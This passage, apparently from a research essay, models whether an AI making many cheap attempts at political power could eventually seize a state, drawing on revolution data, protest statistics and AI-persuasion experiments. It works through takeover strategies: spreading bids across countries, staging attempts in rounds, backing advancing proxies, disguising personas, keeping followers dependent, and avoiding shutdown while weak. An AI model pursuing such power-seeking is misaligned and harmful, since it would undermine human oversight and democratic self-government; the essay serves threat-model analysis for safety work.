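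(1 − x)^α,

where α is a positive number that describes how readily they change things. They are therefore likely to replace a bad part and keep a good one. A new version takes time and gets a random score, so it may be worse than the old one.

If m is zero, people ignore past attempts and success depends only on luck. If they use every past attempt, quality keeps improving and each new attempt takes less time than the last. Between these extremes, the model has a threshold at m = 1/α. Below it, quality improves a little in the first few attempts and then stalls, because people forget a good version before they can make lasting use of it. Above it, quality keeps improving, but once m exceeds 1/α + 1, remembering more does not raise the long-run rate of improvement.

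For example, if α is 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7. Someone who draws on only the last attempt stagnates, while someone who draws on the last two makes progress. Drawing on three gives the same long-run rate of improvement as drawing on all of them. Two people who start out almost alike can therefore end up with very different results.

The records fit this account. Among people and groups that failed many times, those that eventually succeeded did no better than the rest on their first attempt, but by their second they had improved and the rest had not. They also tried again at shorter and shorter intervals. For grant applicants, the interval after n failures was roughly proportional to n^(−0.35), so after ten failures it was a little under half its original length. The timing of the first three failures alone predicted fairly well who would eventually win a grant.

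The model also accounts for the long runs of failure. Reusing old parts preserves good work, but it can also keep people stuck for longer with parts that are only fairly good. It predicts that the chance of at least n failures in a row falls roughly like

e^(−(n/λ)^β),

where λ sets the typical length of a run and β is less than 1. A β of exactly 1 would give the exponential decline expected from luck. Differences between people would help to produce long runs too, as in the earlier examples where nobody knew the success rate, but fixed differences alone would not explain why performance improves.

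Those who succeeded and those who did not had made similar numbers of attempts, but persistence could still make a difference. The unsuccessful group consists of people and organisations that had not tried again for at least five years after their last failure, so it includes no equivalent of an AI that never gives up. If everyone had the same fixed chance of success and some people gave up at random after each failure, the two groups would have the same distribution of earlier failures, even though anyone who kept going would eventually succeed.

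### What complete memory would add

An AI could keep a full record of every attempt and never forget a good idea. In the basic model this helps less than it seems, because a person who remembers a handful of attempts improves at the same long-run rate.

But the basic model assumes that people can see which parts of an attempt were good. Grant reviewers often score parts of an application separately, while nobody hands a defeated party a score for its manifesto, its candidates and its timing. Yin and colleagues consider a variant in which people are unsure which past version was best. A number δ describes how well they can tell. When δ is zero they choose among past versions at random, and when it is very large they always choose the best. If δ is small, continued progress requires

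α + (m − 1)δ > 1.

With α again at 0.6 and δ at 0.1, people need to draw on at least six past attempts, instead of two. With δ at 0.01, they need at least 42. An AI with complete memory could draw on more attempts than any person makes in a career, which could be an advantage in politics, where feedback is poor, though not if δ is zero.

Yin and colleagues use m to reflect more than what people remember, because past experience can become useless. A business idea from the 1990s may be irrelevant today, and a terrorist tactic that attracts publicity leads to tighter security. An AI may have a complete record of 500 attempts, but if only the last three came after voters and governments changed, m is effectively three.

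In the model, attempts speed up because people have fewer parts to rewrite. An AI could rewrite a manifesto in seconds, but it would still have to wait for elections and for people to start trusting its candidates. Success in the model also comes from improving parts the applicant controls, whereas a movement may improve every part of its campaign and still lose because the army supports the government.

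The three records also cover easier tasks than taking over a state. Scientists often win grants, and a terrorist group succeeds by this measure if it kills one person. Terrorist organisations learned fastest and individual scientists slowest, which fits research suggesting that organisations have ways to learn that individuals lack. If that is the reason, an AI with many copies sharing their notes might learn faster still, but Yin and colleagues point out that differences between the fields could also explain the pattern. Their model leaves out competition, so it doesn't account for opponents learning how to stop whoever is making the attempts.

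### When rulers learn too

Opponents mattered a great deal in the post-communist revolutions of 2000 to 2005, when protesters overthrew governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan after fraudulent elections. *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (Beissinger 2007) treats these revolutions as connected, each based partly on earlier successes.

The challengers learned from one another. Serbia's opposition adopted non-violent resistance after several failed attempts to remove Slobodan Milošević, and the student group Otpor played a central part in his fall in 2000. Georgian activists visited Belgrade in spring 2003 and then founded a group called Kmara, which grew from 20 students to 3,000 members and borrowed Otpor's clenched-fist logo. Fourteen leaders of Pora, the Ukrainian youth movement, trained in Serbia. So a method of gaining power, like a slogan, can work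 in several countries, even though the activists had very few cases to learn from.

Rulers were watching the same events, and Beissinger describes two ways they can respond. In what he calls elite defection, officials see governments fall elsewhere, lose confidence in their own and change sides. This happened across much of the Soviet Union in its last years, when many communist officials became nationalists. In elite learning, rulers still believe they can survive, conclude that the fallen governments made mistakes, and make it harder for opponents to use the same approach again.

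After the revolutions in Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, it became more common for ruling elites to learn from earlier revolutions how to prevent another. Governments restricted civil society groups and harassed opposition activists, and some set up their own youth movements. They also turned to manipulating elections without outright fraud, because stolen elections had brought people onto the streets. The Soros Foundation, which had helped to fund Kmara, stopped operating in Belarus, Russia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan because of growing official hostility. Kyrgyzstan's president, Askar Akaev, had at first refused to order violence against protesters. Two months after he fell, Uzbekistan's government massacred up to 500 people at a demonstration in Andijan. Beissinger connects the massacre to Akaev's fall.

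He lists 29 seriously flawed elections in the region between 2000 and 2006. Four of the first 24 led to successful revolutions, but none of the five after the revolution in Kyrgyzstan did. At the earlier rate, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no revolution in five elections anyway. In one of the five, in Albania, the opposition won and had no need for a revolution. The case for elite learning therefore depends more on the countermeasures than on these numbers.

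Later challengers also tended to start in less favourable places. Beissinger identifies six conditions that all four successful cases shared, including a significant opposition presence in parliament and weakened ties between the government and the police or army. None of the countries with elections due from 2007 to 2010 had all six. Success would probably have become harder even if rulers had learned nothing, because the most vulnerable governments fell first. If an AI began with the easiest countries, its success rate would fall for the same reason.

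Kyrgyzstan was the exception among the successful cases. Its opposition could gather at most 15,000 protesters, while the earlier revolutions had brought out between 100,000 and a million. It succeeded when government supporters attacked a demonstration and angry protesters stormed the presidential palace, which the opposition leaders had not planned. Challengers can win, then, by departing from the method that rulers have learned to stop. Rulers' lessons also don't protect them forever. Protesters in Armenia forced their prime minister to resign in 2018, although an imitation of Georgia's revolution had failed there in 2004.

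Defenders facing an AI would have some of the same advantages. They could fix a weakness that a movement had exploited without knowing that an AI was behind that movement or linking it to any other. For example, after one party hid the source of its money, parliaments in several countries could tighten their rules on donations. This kind of learning makes later attempts less likely to succeed but does not stop the AI from making them.

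However, the AI would learn from more failures, because it would know about all its attempts, including the hundreds that collapsed before anyone outside had heard of them. Defenders learn mostly from attempts that become visible, and they learn far more from a success than from a small party that dissolves after two years. Also, much of what the post-communist rulers learned was how to repress people. A democracy could not close down civil society groups to keep out an AI without giving up much of what it was trying to protect, so its defences might improve more slowly.

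### Rates that rise and fall

Let p₁ be the success rate on the first attempt, p₂ the rate on the second, and so on. If the attempts are independent apart from these changes, the chance that the first n all fail is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance that all n attempts fail is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the sum of the success rates grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero, so an AI that never stops trying is certain to succeed eventually.

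If the sum of the success rates instead approaches a finite limit, even endless attempts don't make success certain, unless a single attempt is certain to succeed. The chance of any success after a given point is at most the sum of the remaining rates. That sum eventually falls below one, so the AI may fail at every remaining attempt, and it may also have failed at all the earlier ones.

Suppose that the rate starts at 1% and k is the number of the attempt. The table shows the chance of at least one success for four ways in which the rate might change:

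| Success rate on attempt k | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% / k | 3.5% | 5.1% | 13% |
| 1% throughout | 18% | 63% | over 99.999% |
| 1% × √k | 47% | 99.9% | certain |

In the first row, the second attempt has a success rate of 0.25% and the third 0.11%. The rates add up to at most 1% × π²/6, or about 1.6%, however many attempts the AI makes. More than half of its total chance comes from the first attempt.

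In the second row the sum diverges, but extremely slowly. The AI is certain to succeed eventually, but a million attempts give it only a 13% chance, and a 50% chance would take about 7 × 10²⁹ attempts. We can therefore infer little from this long-run certainty about the AI's chances in any number of attempts it could actually make.

In the last row, the rate on the twentieth attempt is about 4.5%. No single attempt is likely to succeed, but the chance of at least one success in 20 is 47%, compared with 18% if the AI learns nothing. The rate can't follow this pattern indefinitely, because it would reach 100% on the 10,000th attempt.

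Both sides may learn at once. Suppose the AI's learning multiplies its rate by √k while the defenders' learning divides it by k. The rate then falls as 1%/√k. After 100 attempts, the AI's chance of at least one success is 17%, compared with 63% if neither side had learned. But the sum of the rates still grows without limit, and after 10,000 attempts the chance is 86%. If the AI's learning multiplies the rate by k^a and the defenders' learning divides it by k^b, the sum stays finite, and the AI may never succeed, only if b exceeds a by more than 1. Defenders with a smaller lead only delay its success.

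The rate may also stop falling. If defenders reduce it from 1% to 0.1% but can get it no lower, the next 1,000 attempts still give the AI a 63% chance of at least one success. There may always be some country with a discredited government and a divided army, whatever other governments have learned. Defenders' learning will protect against a very large number of attempts only if the rate keeps falling towards zero, and falls fast enough. The post-communist cases suggest that the rate can fall after a few successes, but there are far too few of them to show how fast or how far.

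These formulas assume that the AI makes its attempts one after another and that each benefits from all those before it. An AI can't learn from the outcome of one attempt in time to improve another that runs alongside it. If each attempt takes five years, 20 in sequence take a century. An AI that made all 20 at once would finish in five years, but every attempt would have the starting success rate of 1%, and the chance of at least one success would be 18% instead of 47%.

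Working in rounds would preserve most of the benefit. Suppose the AI makes five attempts at a time and improves between rounds as much as it would after five attempts in sequence. Its success rates in the four rounds are then 1%, 2.4%, 3.3% and 4%, and the chance of at least one success is about 42% after 20 years. The defenders would also have those 20 years to learn and could change their laws between rounds.

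## Whether cheap attempts are worth as much as costly ones

The argument from numbers depends on the assumption that an AI can raise the number of attempts, n, without lowering the success rate, p. Whether it can depends on why the extra attempts are cheap. An attempt may be cheap because less work goes into it, as when an AI writes a party's programme in an afternoon and sends nobody to knock on doors. This should lower p. An attempt may also be cheap because the same work costs less, as when software answers the letters that a party used to pay people to answer. This should not lower p unless the expense was part of what won people over.

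How far p falls when less work goes into each attempt depends on how success grows with effort. Suppose an AI has 10,000 units of effort to spend, and a bid that gets 1,000 units succeeds 10% of the time. The AI can make ten bids of that size, or 1,000 bids with ten units each. Ten large bids give it a 65% chance of at least one success. The table shows what 1,000 small bids would give it if p is proportional to effort raised to some power k:

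| Value of k | Success rate of a small bid | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

If k is below 1, the first units of effort add the most to a bid's chance of success, so the AI should spread its effort thinly over many bids. If k is above 1, it should concentrate on a few, as would a party that can't win anything until it has branches in most of the country. Putting more effort into the promising bids would help only if ten units were enough to show which ones they were.

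### Cost as a signal

Even if an AI does all the work a human organiser would do, people may take its movement less seriously because building it took so little sacrifice. Supporting a movement that is about to collapse is dangerous. A recruit may lose a job, an official a career, and a soldier who disobeys an order may go to prison. So they want to know whether the movement will last, and one of the few clues is how much other people have already given up for it.

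Suppose an army officer thinks that one new movement in ten is serious enough to last. In the past, 80% of serious movements and 5% of flimsy ones could bring 100,000 people onto the streets. After seeing a march of that size, the officer should put the chance that the movement is serious at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

Now suppose AI makes marches so easy to organise that 95% of serious movements and 60% of flimsy ones can hold one. The same calculation gives 15%. The march is as big as before, but the officer has much less reason to change sides. This would also hurt human movements, including those that never used AI.

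*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several reasons why AI might persuade better than people. It never tires of talking, costs less, and has no reputation to worry about. The lack of a reputation may also be a weakness. When a priest or a union leader endorses a movement, followers know that a reputation built over decades is at stake. An AI that can replace a discredited persona the next day has much less to lose, so its endorsement should count for less with anyone who knows this.

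Calls to action that take little effort can also frighten people away. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who studies mass movements, gives an example in Nicholasen's interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. In 2011, someone in Sudan's security services allegedly created a Facebook event announcing an uprising. About 17,000 people said they would come, and security forces rounded up a number of those who came. Anyone who remembers such a trap has good reason to ignore organisers they have never met.

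The objection is weaker than it appears, because officers are impressed mostly by what the marchers themselves risk or sacrifice. An AI can make a protest easy to organise without making it safe to attend. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes recent youth movements as largely leaderless and digitally organised, which makes organising easier. But during the student-led protests in Bangladesh in 2024, the government killed hundreds of protesters in July, and the outrage forced the prime minister to flee in August.

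Soldiers and police may also respond to who is in the crowd. When protesters converged on Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on them. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). An AI can produce that effect by persuading a thousand local people to march, but not by creating a thousand personas.

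The signal also depends on how much effort and sacrifice people believe went into the movement. An AI would try to make a persona look like someone who had worked for the cause for years. This could work until people came to expect such deception, after which even honest organisers would find it harder to show that they were serious.

### Protests that are easy to assemble

Making protests easier to organise may also weaken a movement from the inside. In a passage from *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the University of North Carolina quotes, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that the tedious work of organising a protest used to leave organisers with ways of making decisions and keeping up momentum. Digital tools let a movement skip that work, so it can gather a huge crowd before it has any way of deciding what the crowd should do next.

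The 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park grew quickly as messages and photographs spread on social media, and they seemed a major challenge to the Turkish government. But they lacked the foundations to last, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018).

Tufekci holds that movements are only as powerful as the capacities they signal. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, lists the three she considers most important. Narrative capacity is the ability to get the public's attention and tell the movement's story. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt the government's business, and electoral capacity is the ability to threaten politicians' chances of re-election. Language models make it easier to tell a story, but a strike still needs workers who will go without pay, and an electoral threat still needs voters who will turn out.

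### More campaigns and a lower success rate

Mass movements have become more common, so their record partly tests whether the success rate, p, stays the same as the number of attempts, n, rises. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a country's leaders or win territorial independence. Of these, 303 involved organised armed resistance and 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as protests and strikes. A campaign counted as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak.

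By 2019, 565 of the campaigns had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

These success rates are much too high to use as p for an AI that starts from nothing, because Chenoweth's original dataset included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, according to Harvard Magazine. A campaign also counts as a success if the government falls, even if the campaign's leaders don't take over.

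The changes over time are more useful:

| Decade | New nonviolent campaigns | Success rate | Average peak participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 60 or fewer | 65% | 2.7% of the population |
| 2000s | 60 | above 40% | lower than in the 1990s |
| 2010s | 96 | below 34% | 1.3% of the population |

As campaigns became more common, they became smaller and won less often. This fits the claim that cheap attempts are weaker, but the argument from numbers depends on the expected number of successes, np. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, the number of campaigns (n) rose by 60%, so expected successes would have fallen only if the success rate (p) had dropped by more than 37.5%. If the rate in the 2000s was between 40% and 65%, campaigns begun in that decade produced between 24 and 39 successes, compared with at most about 33 for those begun in the 2010s. The total may therefore have gone up or down.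 These figures are rough, because some of the 96 campaigns begun in the 2010s were still going at the end of 2019.

The average success rate could also fall without any campaign becoming weaker. Suppose 60 campaigns would have happened anyway and half of them succeeded, giving 30 successes. If easier organising added 36 weak campaigns with a success rate of 7%, there would be about 32.5 successes in 96 campaigns. The success rate would drop to 34%, even though slightly more governments fell. An AI in this position would gain little from each cheap attempt, but its costly attempts would succeed as often as before.

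Chenoweth at first wondered whether the decline was a statistical effect of the large increase in campaigns, but came to doubt it because armed campaigns have become both rarer and less successful. That is good evidence that something else contributed too, though weak campaigns could still account for part of the decline.

Some other explanations concern governments. The regimes that remain may be harder to topple because they have secured their allies and jailed their opponents. Chenoweth finds this explanation unsatisfying because observers tend to call a government resilient until it falls and weak afterwards. Rulers may have learned from earlier revolts. The United States may have become less willing to restrain friendly autocrats. Chenoweth replies that the United States installed several of them, and that campaigns have depended much more on mass participation and winning over soldiers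 and business leaders than on foreign governments.

In 2020 Chenoweth was more convinced by changes in the movements themselves. They were smaller, relied too heavily on street demonstrations, and neglected general strikes and other more disruptive methods. Social media helped them gather crowds at short notice but left them poorly equipped to plan or negotiate, and made them easier to monitor. The share of nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe also rose from about a third to more than half, and such campaigns tend to do worse. In an interview published by the Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that the vast majority of successful nonviolent movements had used many more methods than demonstrations.

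Cheap digital organising can't fully explain the decline, though. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date it from 2001, before Facebook or Twitter existed. Armed campaigns, which are much harder to assemble online, have succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010. The superpowers stopped funding them after the Cold War, but that hardly explains why their success rate was still falling twenty years later. By 2025, Chenoweth was putting more weight on the loyalty of security forces, which now defect less often. If loyal soldiers are the main obstacle, they will block an AI's costly attempts as well as its cheap ones.

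Since 2020, youth-led protests have toppled governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, and activists in Nepal used Discord, a chat platform, to choose an interim prime minister. These cases show that a movement can grow quickly, with little formal organisation, and still bring down a government. It's unclear how typical they are, because no separate success rate for the 2020s is available. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, but it doesn't define defeat, so this figure is hard to compare with the success rate of just under 34%.

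Bringing down a government also doesn't guarantee control over what replaces it. In Madagascar, the army took power. Thaler (2026) notes in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* that later elections in Bangladesh produced a prime minister from the political establishment. Thaler warns that movements without a hierarchy often agree on what they oppose but not on what should replace it, which lets better-organised groups take over. Chenoweth and Cebul add that a movement with no central authority struggles to make credible promises in negotiations.

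An AI could try to be the better-organised group. It might start a leaderless protest, which takes little effort, to bring down the government while preparing a disciplined party to take its place. But the party would need candidates, money and a reputation before the government fell, so the AI would still have to put a lot of effort into building an organisation.

### Competition for attention

Attempts aimed at the same public also compete for its attention. Suppose people in one country give new political movements a million hours of attention a month, and a movement needs 50,000 of those hours to grow. At most 20 movements can grow at once. If 100 movements share the time equally, each gets 10,000 hours and none of them grows. In practice a few movements would get most of the attention, so some could still grow, but the hundredth would add very little to the AI's chances.

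The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 shows that a large operation can get only a small share of users' attention. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the agency in the eight months before the election. In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was most active, the average user's feed contained about four of its posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

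Even the average is misleading, because 1% of users saw most of the posts and the median user saw none that month. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of those Republicans probably supported Donald Trump already. The top 1% of the agency's accounts supplied 89% of its posts that reached users' feeds, so most of its other accounts added almost nothing.

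Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Their estimate of the change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They did not study turnout separately, though one of their three voting measures counted people who had preferred a candidate and then stayed at home. The study is observational and covers only Twitter, so it can't rule out every effect. It also looks at short public posts, so it provides little evidence about what an AI could achieve in long private conversations.

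Private conversations have a similar limit, however, because they take up people's time even if an AI could hold them cheaply. A 14-minute talk with each of ten million adults would take up about 2.3 million hours of their time.

Attempts in different countries compete much less for attention. If an AI made five bids in each of the United Nations' 193 member states, as imagined earlier, the bids would rarely compete with one another, while 965 bids in one country would compete constantly. This gives an AI another reason to spread out, besides avoiding correlated failure.

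### When cheap conversations are better

The strongest evidence against the objection comes from experiments in which the cheaper persuader was also the better one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments described at the outset. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

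The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

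The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

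The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume, which AI can produce at little cost. Paying a human more wouldn't enable them to write 294 words in a second. But a candidate at a public meeting can't talk that fast either, so an AI that speaks through human proxies may do no better than a skilled human. The persuaders and listeners in the experiments were also strangers, so the AI's advantage may not extend to conversations between friends or trusted colleagues.

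Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI still had an advantage, but a movement could not rely on one conversation to keep its supporters. An AI could talk to people repeatedly, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues don't yet know whether that would maintain or increase the effect.

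### From changed opinions to lasting effort

An AI seeking power through persuasion needs people who will act on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the conversations with canvassers nor those with the AI had a detectable effect on what they gave.

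*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

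The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions most but produced the smallest increase in signatures. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI may therefore be better at mobilising existing supporters than at turning opponents into active followers. If so, its attempts will depend on each country already having enough discontented people.

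The first experiment also included a tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause. Talking to the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Clicks and signatures are hard to compare, but this result is a reason not to assume that someone who signs a petition will also do dull work for months, let alone go to prison for the cause.

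How long people stay can matter as much as how many join. If an AI's movement recruits 100,000 people a year but loses 80% of its members each year, its membership levels off at 125,000 (100,000/0.8). A human movement that recruits only 20,000 a year but loses 10% of its members would overtake it in the tenth year and eventually level off at 200,000. The AI's movement is larger for the first nine years, so an AI with a high dropout rate could still do well if it needed a crowd only briefly, for example during a crisis.

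People have already acted for chatbots or with their encouragement, but in the known cases no persona has come close to getting many people to do hard and dangerous work for years in pursuit of the AI's goals. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Complaining took very little effort. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had encouraged him. He took an enormous risk, but the idea was his own, and he acted alone.

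A persona might do better if it had years to build relationships. Harvard Magazine says James Lawson, a strategist of the American civil rights movement, prepared for protests by visiting people at home and listening to them, day after day, for months. An AI could listen to every member of a movement, at least by text or telephone. It could also keep records, settle disputes and plan strikes, work that Tufekci says quick movements skip. Chenoweth's research group is studying whether AI tools could help democratic movements plan and find weak spots among a government's allies. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking have found that choosing targets carefully can set off a cascade of defections even when a movement has few participants. An AI that could identify the right officials and talk to each of them might therefore need a much smaller crowd.

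But if Tufekci is right, the old way of organising also taught members to make decisions together. If an AI did all that work for them, they might never learn. The AI might prefer this, because members who can't run the movement themselves can't easily take it over. They would also be badly prepared to carry on if someone cut off their access to the AI.

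## Whether one success is enough

How much one success matters depends on what the AI wins. Five prizes are easy to confuse:

| Prize | What the AI gains | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation, such as a union | Members, money and a known name | Members leave or elect new leaders |
| A political party | Candidates and a place on the ballot | Voters desert it, or rivals inside take over |
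| A small state | Taxes, police and a territory outside the reach of the AI's developer | An election, a coup, sanctions or an invasion |
| A major state | A large army and economy, perhaps with authority over leading AI companies | An election, a coup or a revolt, perhaps with help from rival powers |
| Power that others cannot reverse | Control that lasts whatever anyone else does | They can't |

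Later defeats can undo an AI's success unless its power is irreversible. Many attempts therefore make up for a low success rate only if one success brings irreversible power or a smaller prize that reliably leads to it. The historical success rates use a lower standard, because they count a movement as successful once its leaders direct a government, even if they later lose it. Suppose that an attempt has a 1% chance of winning a state and that one such win in 20 leads to irreversible power. Each attempt then has a 0.05% chance of leading to irreversible power. With 1,000 independent attempts, the AI is almost certain to win at least one state but has only a 39% chance of gaining irreversible power.

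It may also matter which state the AI wins. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that if a small group used AI to seize power in the country that leads AI development (currently the United States, possibly China later), it could go on to control the rest of the world and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. If the AI needs one of those two countries, only ten of the 965 bids imagined earlier, five per country, would count. If each of the ten has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 9.6%, and bids in such powerful countries would probably be harder than average.

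*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a lower bar, since it treats a twentieth-century dictator's power as enough. That much power is more plausibly enough in a large industrial country than in a small one, which would probably have to import chips and machinery from countries that could refuse to sell them.

### Partial wins

An AI might not need to control everything. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI with unusual values could spread them by writing, making videos, or taking them for granted in conversations with billions of people. The writer suggests that taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future. If so, a 50% chance of gaining that 1% is worth five times as much to the AI as a 0.1% chance of gaining everything.

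On this view, success comes in degrees, and an AI could benefit from many small wins without taking control of a state. Such an AI would also be easier to notice, because it would promote its values openly instead of hiding them until it was strong enough to take over. The writer is unsure how bad the result would be, since people might not mind an AI changing their symbols and slang to suit its tastes. One commenter replied that the harm depends on how much the AI wants, because one that wanted people to spend all their time serving its values would be much more dangerous.

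The weak point is the assumption that an AI would keep a small share of the world. The writer concedes that an AI with 1% of the world might later lose it, but notes that it might also gain everything, and is unsure whether the chance of that is above or below 1%. For a misaligned AI, the chance could be much lower, because people who discovered what it was doing might shut it down while it was still weak.

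### Needing several wins

If one small state is not enough, several might be. For example, an AI might want three governments that can trade with one another when others impose sanctions. With 100 independent attempts at 1%, the chance of exactly k successes is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 100. This gives 36.6% for no successes, 37.0% for one and 18.5% for two. The chance of at least three is what remains, about 8%.

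| Attempts at 1% each | At least one success | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.95% | 99.7% |

Needing three successes is a serious obstacle for an AI that can make only 100 attempts. But about 325 attempts would restore the 63% chance, so the requirement would make little difference to an AI that can make thousands. It also matters less when successes come in groups. In the earlier example where society has a 10% chance of being open, 100 attempts are almost as likely to produce three successes as one, with both chances just under 10%.

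The AI may also need to hold several gains at once. Suppose it wins a country every five years on average and keeps each for ten years. It then holds two on average, and if the wins come at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of holding at least three at any moment. Keeping each country twice as long would help it as much as winning countries twice as often.

### Keeping the gains from a failure

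The best argument that many attempts can make up for a low success rate is that a failed attempt may leave saved progress, meaning gains such as followers, money or offices that can help the next attempt.

Suppose a bid has four stages (gathering a following, building a party, winning a region and taking the state) and a one-in-ten chance of passing each. If every failure sends the AI back to the beginning, only one bid in 10,000 succeeds. Every bid attempts the first stage, a tenth attempt the second, a hundredth the third and a thousandth the fourth, so a bid averages 1.111 stage attempts. The AI needs about 11,000 stage attempts on average to succeed once. If it keeps each gain and repeats only the stage it failed, it needs an average of ten attempts per stage, or 40 in all.

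This difference arises because the AI doesn't repeat stages it has already passed. It doesn't come from learning, since the chance of passing each stage stays at one in ten.

Simon (1962) made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts and has a one-in-100 chance of being interrupted while adding any part. When Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts when interrupted. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation of the expected steps gives about 2,000 times.

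Simon was writing about how complex forms evolve, and he concluded that the time needed depends critically on whether there are stable intermediate forms. The same condition applies to bids for power. A registered party with paid staff may survive a lost election, while a protest crowd may be gone within a week. In the four-stage example, even a modest chance of losing everything makes a large difference:

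| Chance that a failed stage wipes out all earlier gains | Average number of stage attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 10% | about 130 |
| 25% | about 490 |
| 50% | about 2,000 |
| 100% | about 11,000 |

Saved progress also helps much less if most of the difficulty lies in one stage. Suppose the AI passes each of the first three stages half the time, but has only a one-in-1,250 chance of taking the state. A bid that starts from nothing still succeeds one time in 10,000, but an AI that keeps every gain now needs an average of 1,256 stage attempts instead of 40. If loyal armies stop nearly all movements, already having a following and a party does little to help the AI get past them.

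### Backing the proxies that advance

The proposal to concentrate on successful human proxies can work in the same way. It saves effort, as in the earlier three-stage example, and it also raises the chance of success if a proxy who advances gives the AI several tries at the next stage. For example, a party that has won a region can run a new presidential candidate after the first one loses.

With up to 20 tries at each of the four stages, the AI has an 88% chance of passing any one stage and a 60% chance of passing all four, using at most 80 tries. If it had to start over from the first stage after each failure, 80 tries would give it about a 0.7% chance of passing all four.

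Researchers use a similar method to simulate very rare events. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, considers events with a chance of less than one in ten billion, which ordinary simulations would almost never produce. The algorithm runs many copies of a process, repeatedly drops those that have made the least progress, and replaces them with copies that start further along than the dropped ones got. It then calculates the chance of the event from the chances of the separate steps, each of which is far more likely than the event itself.

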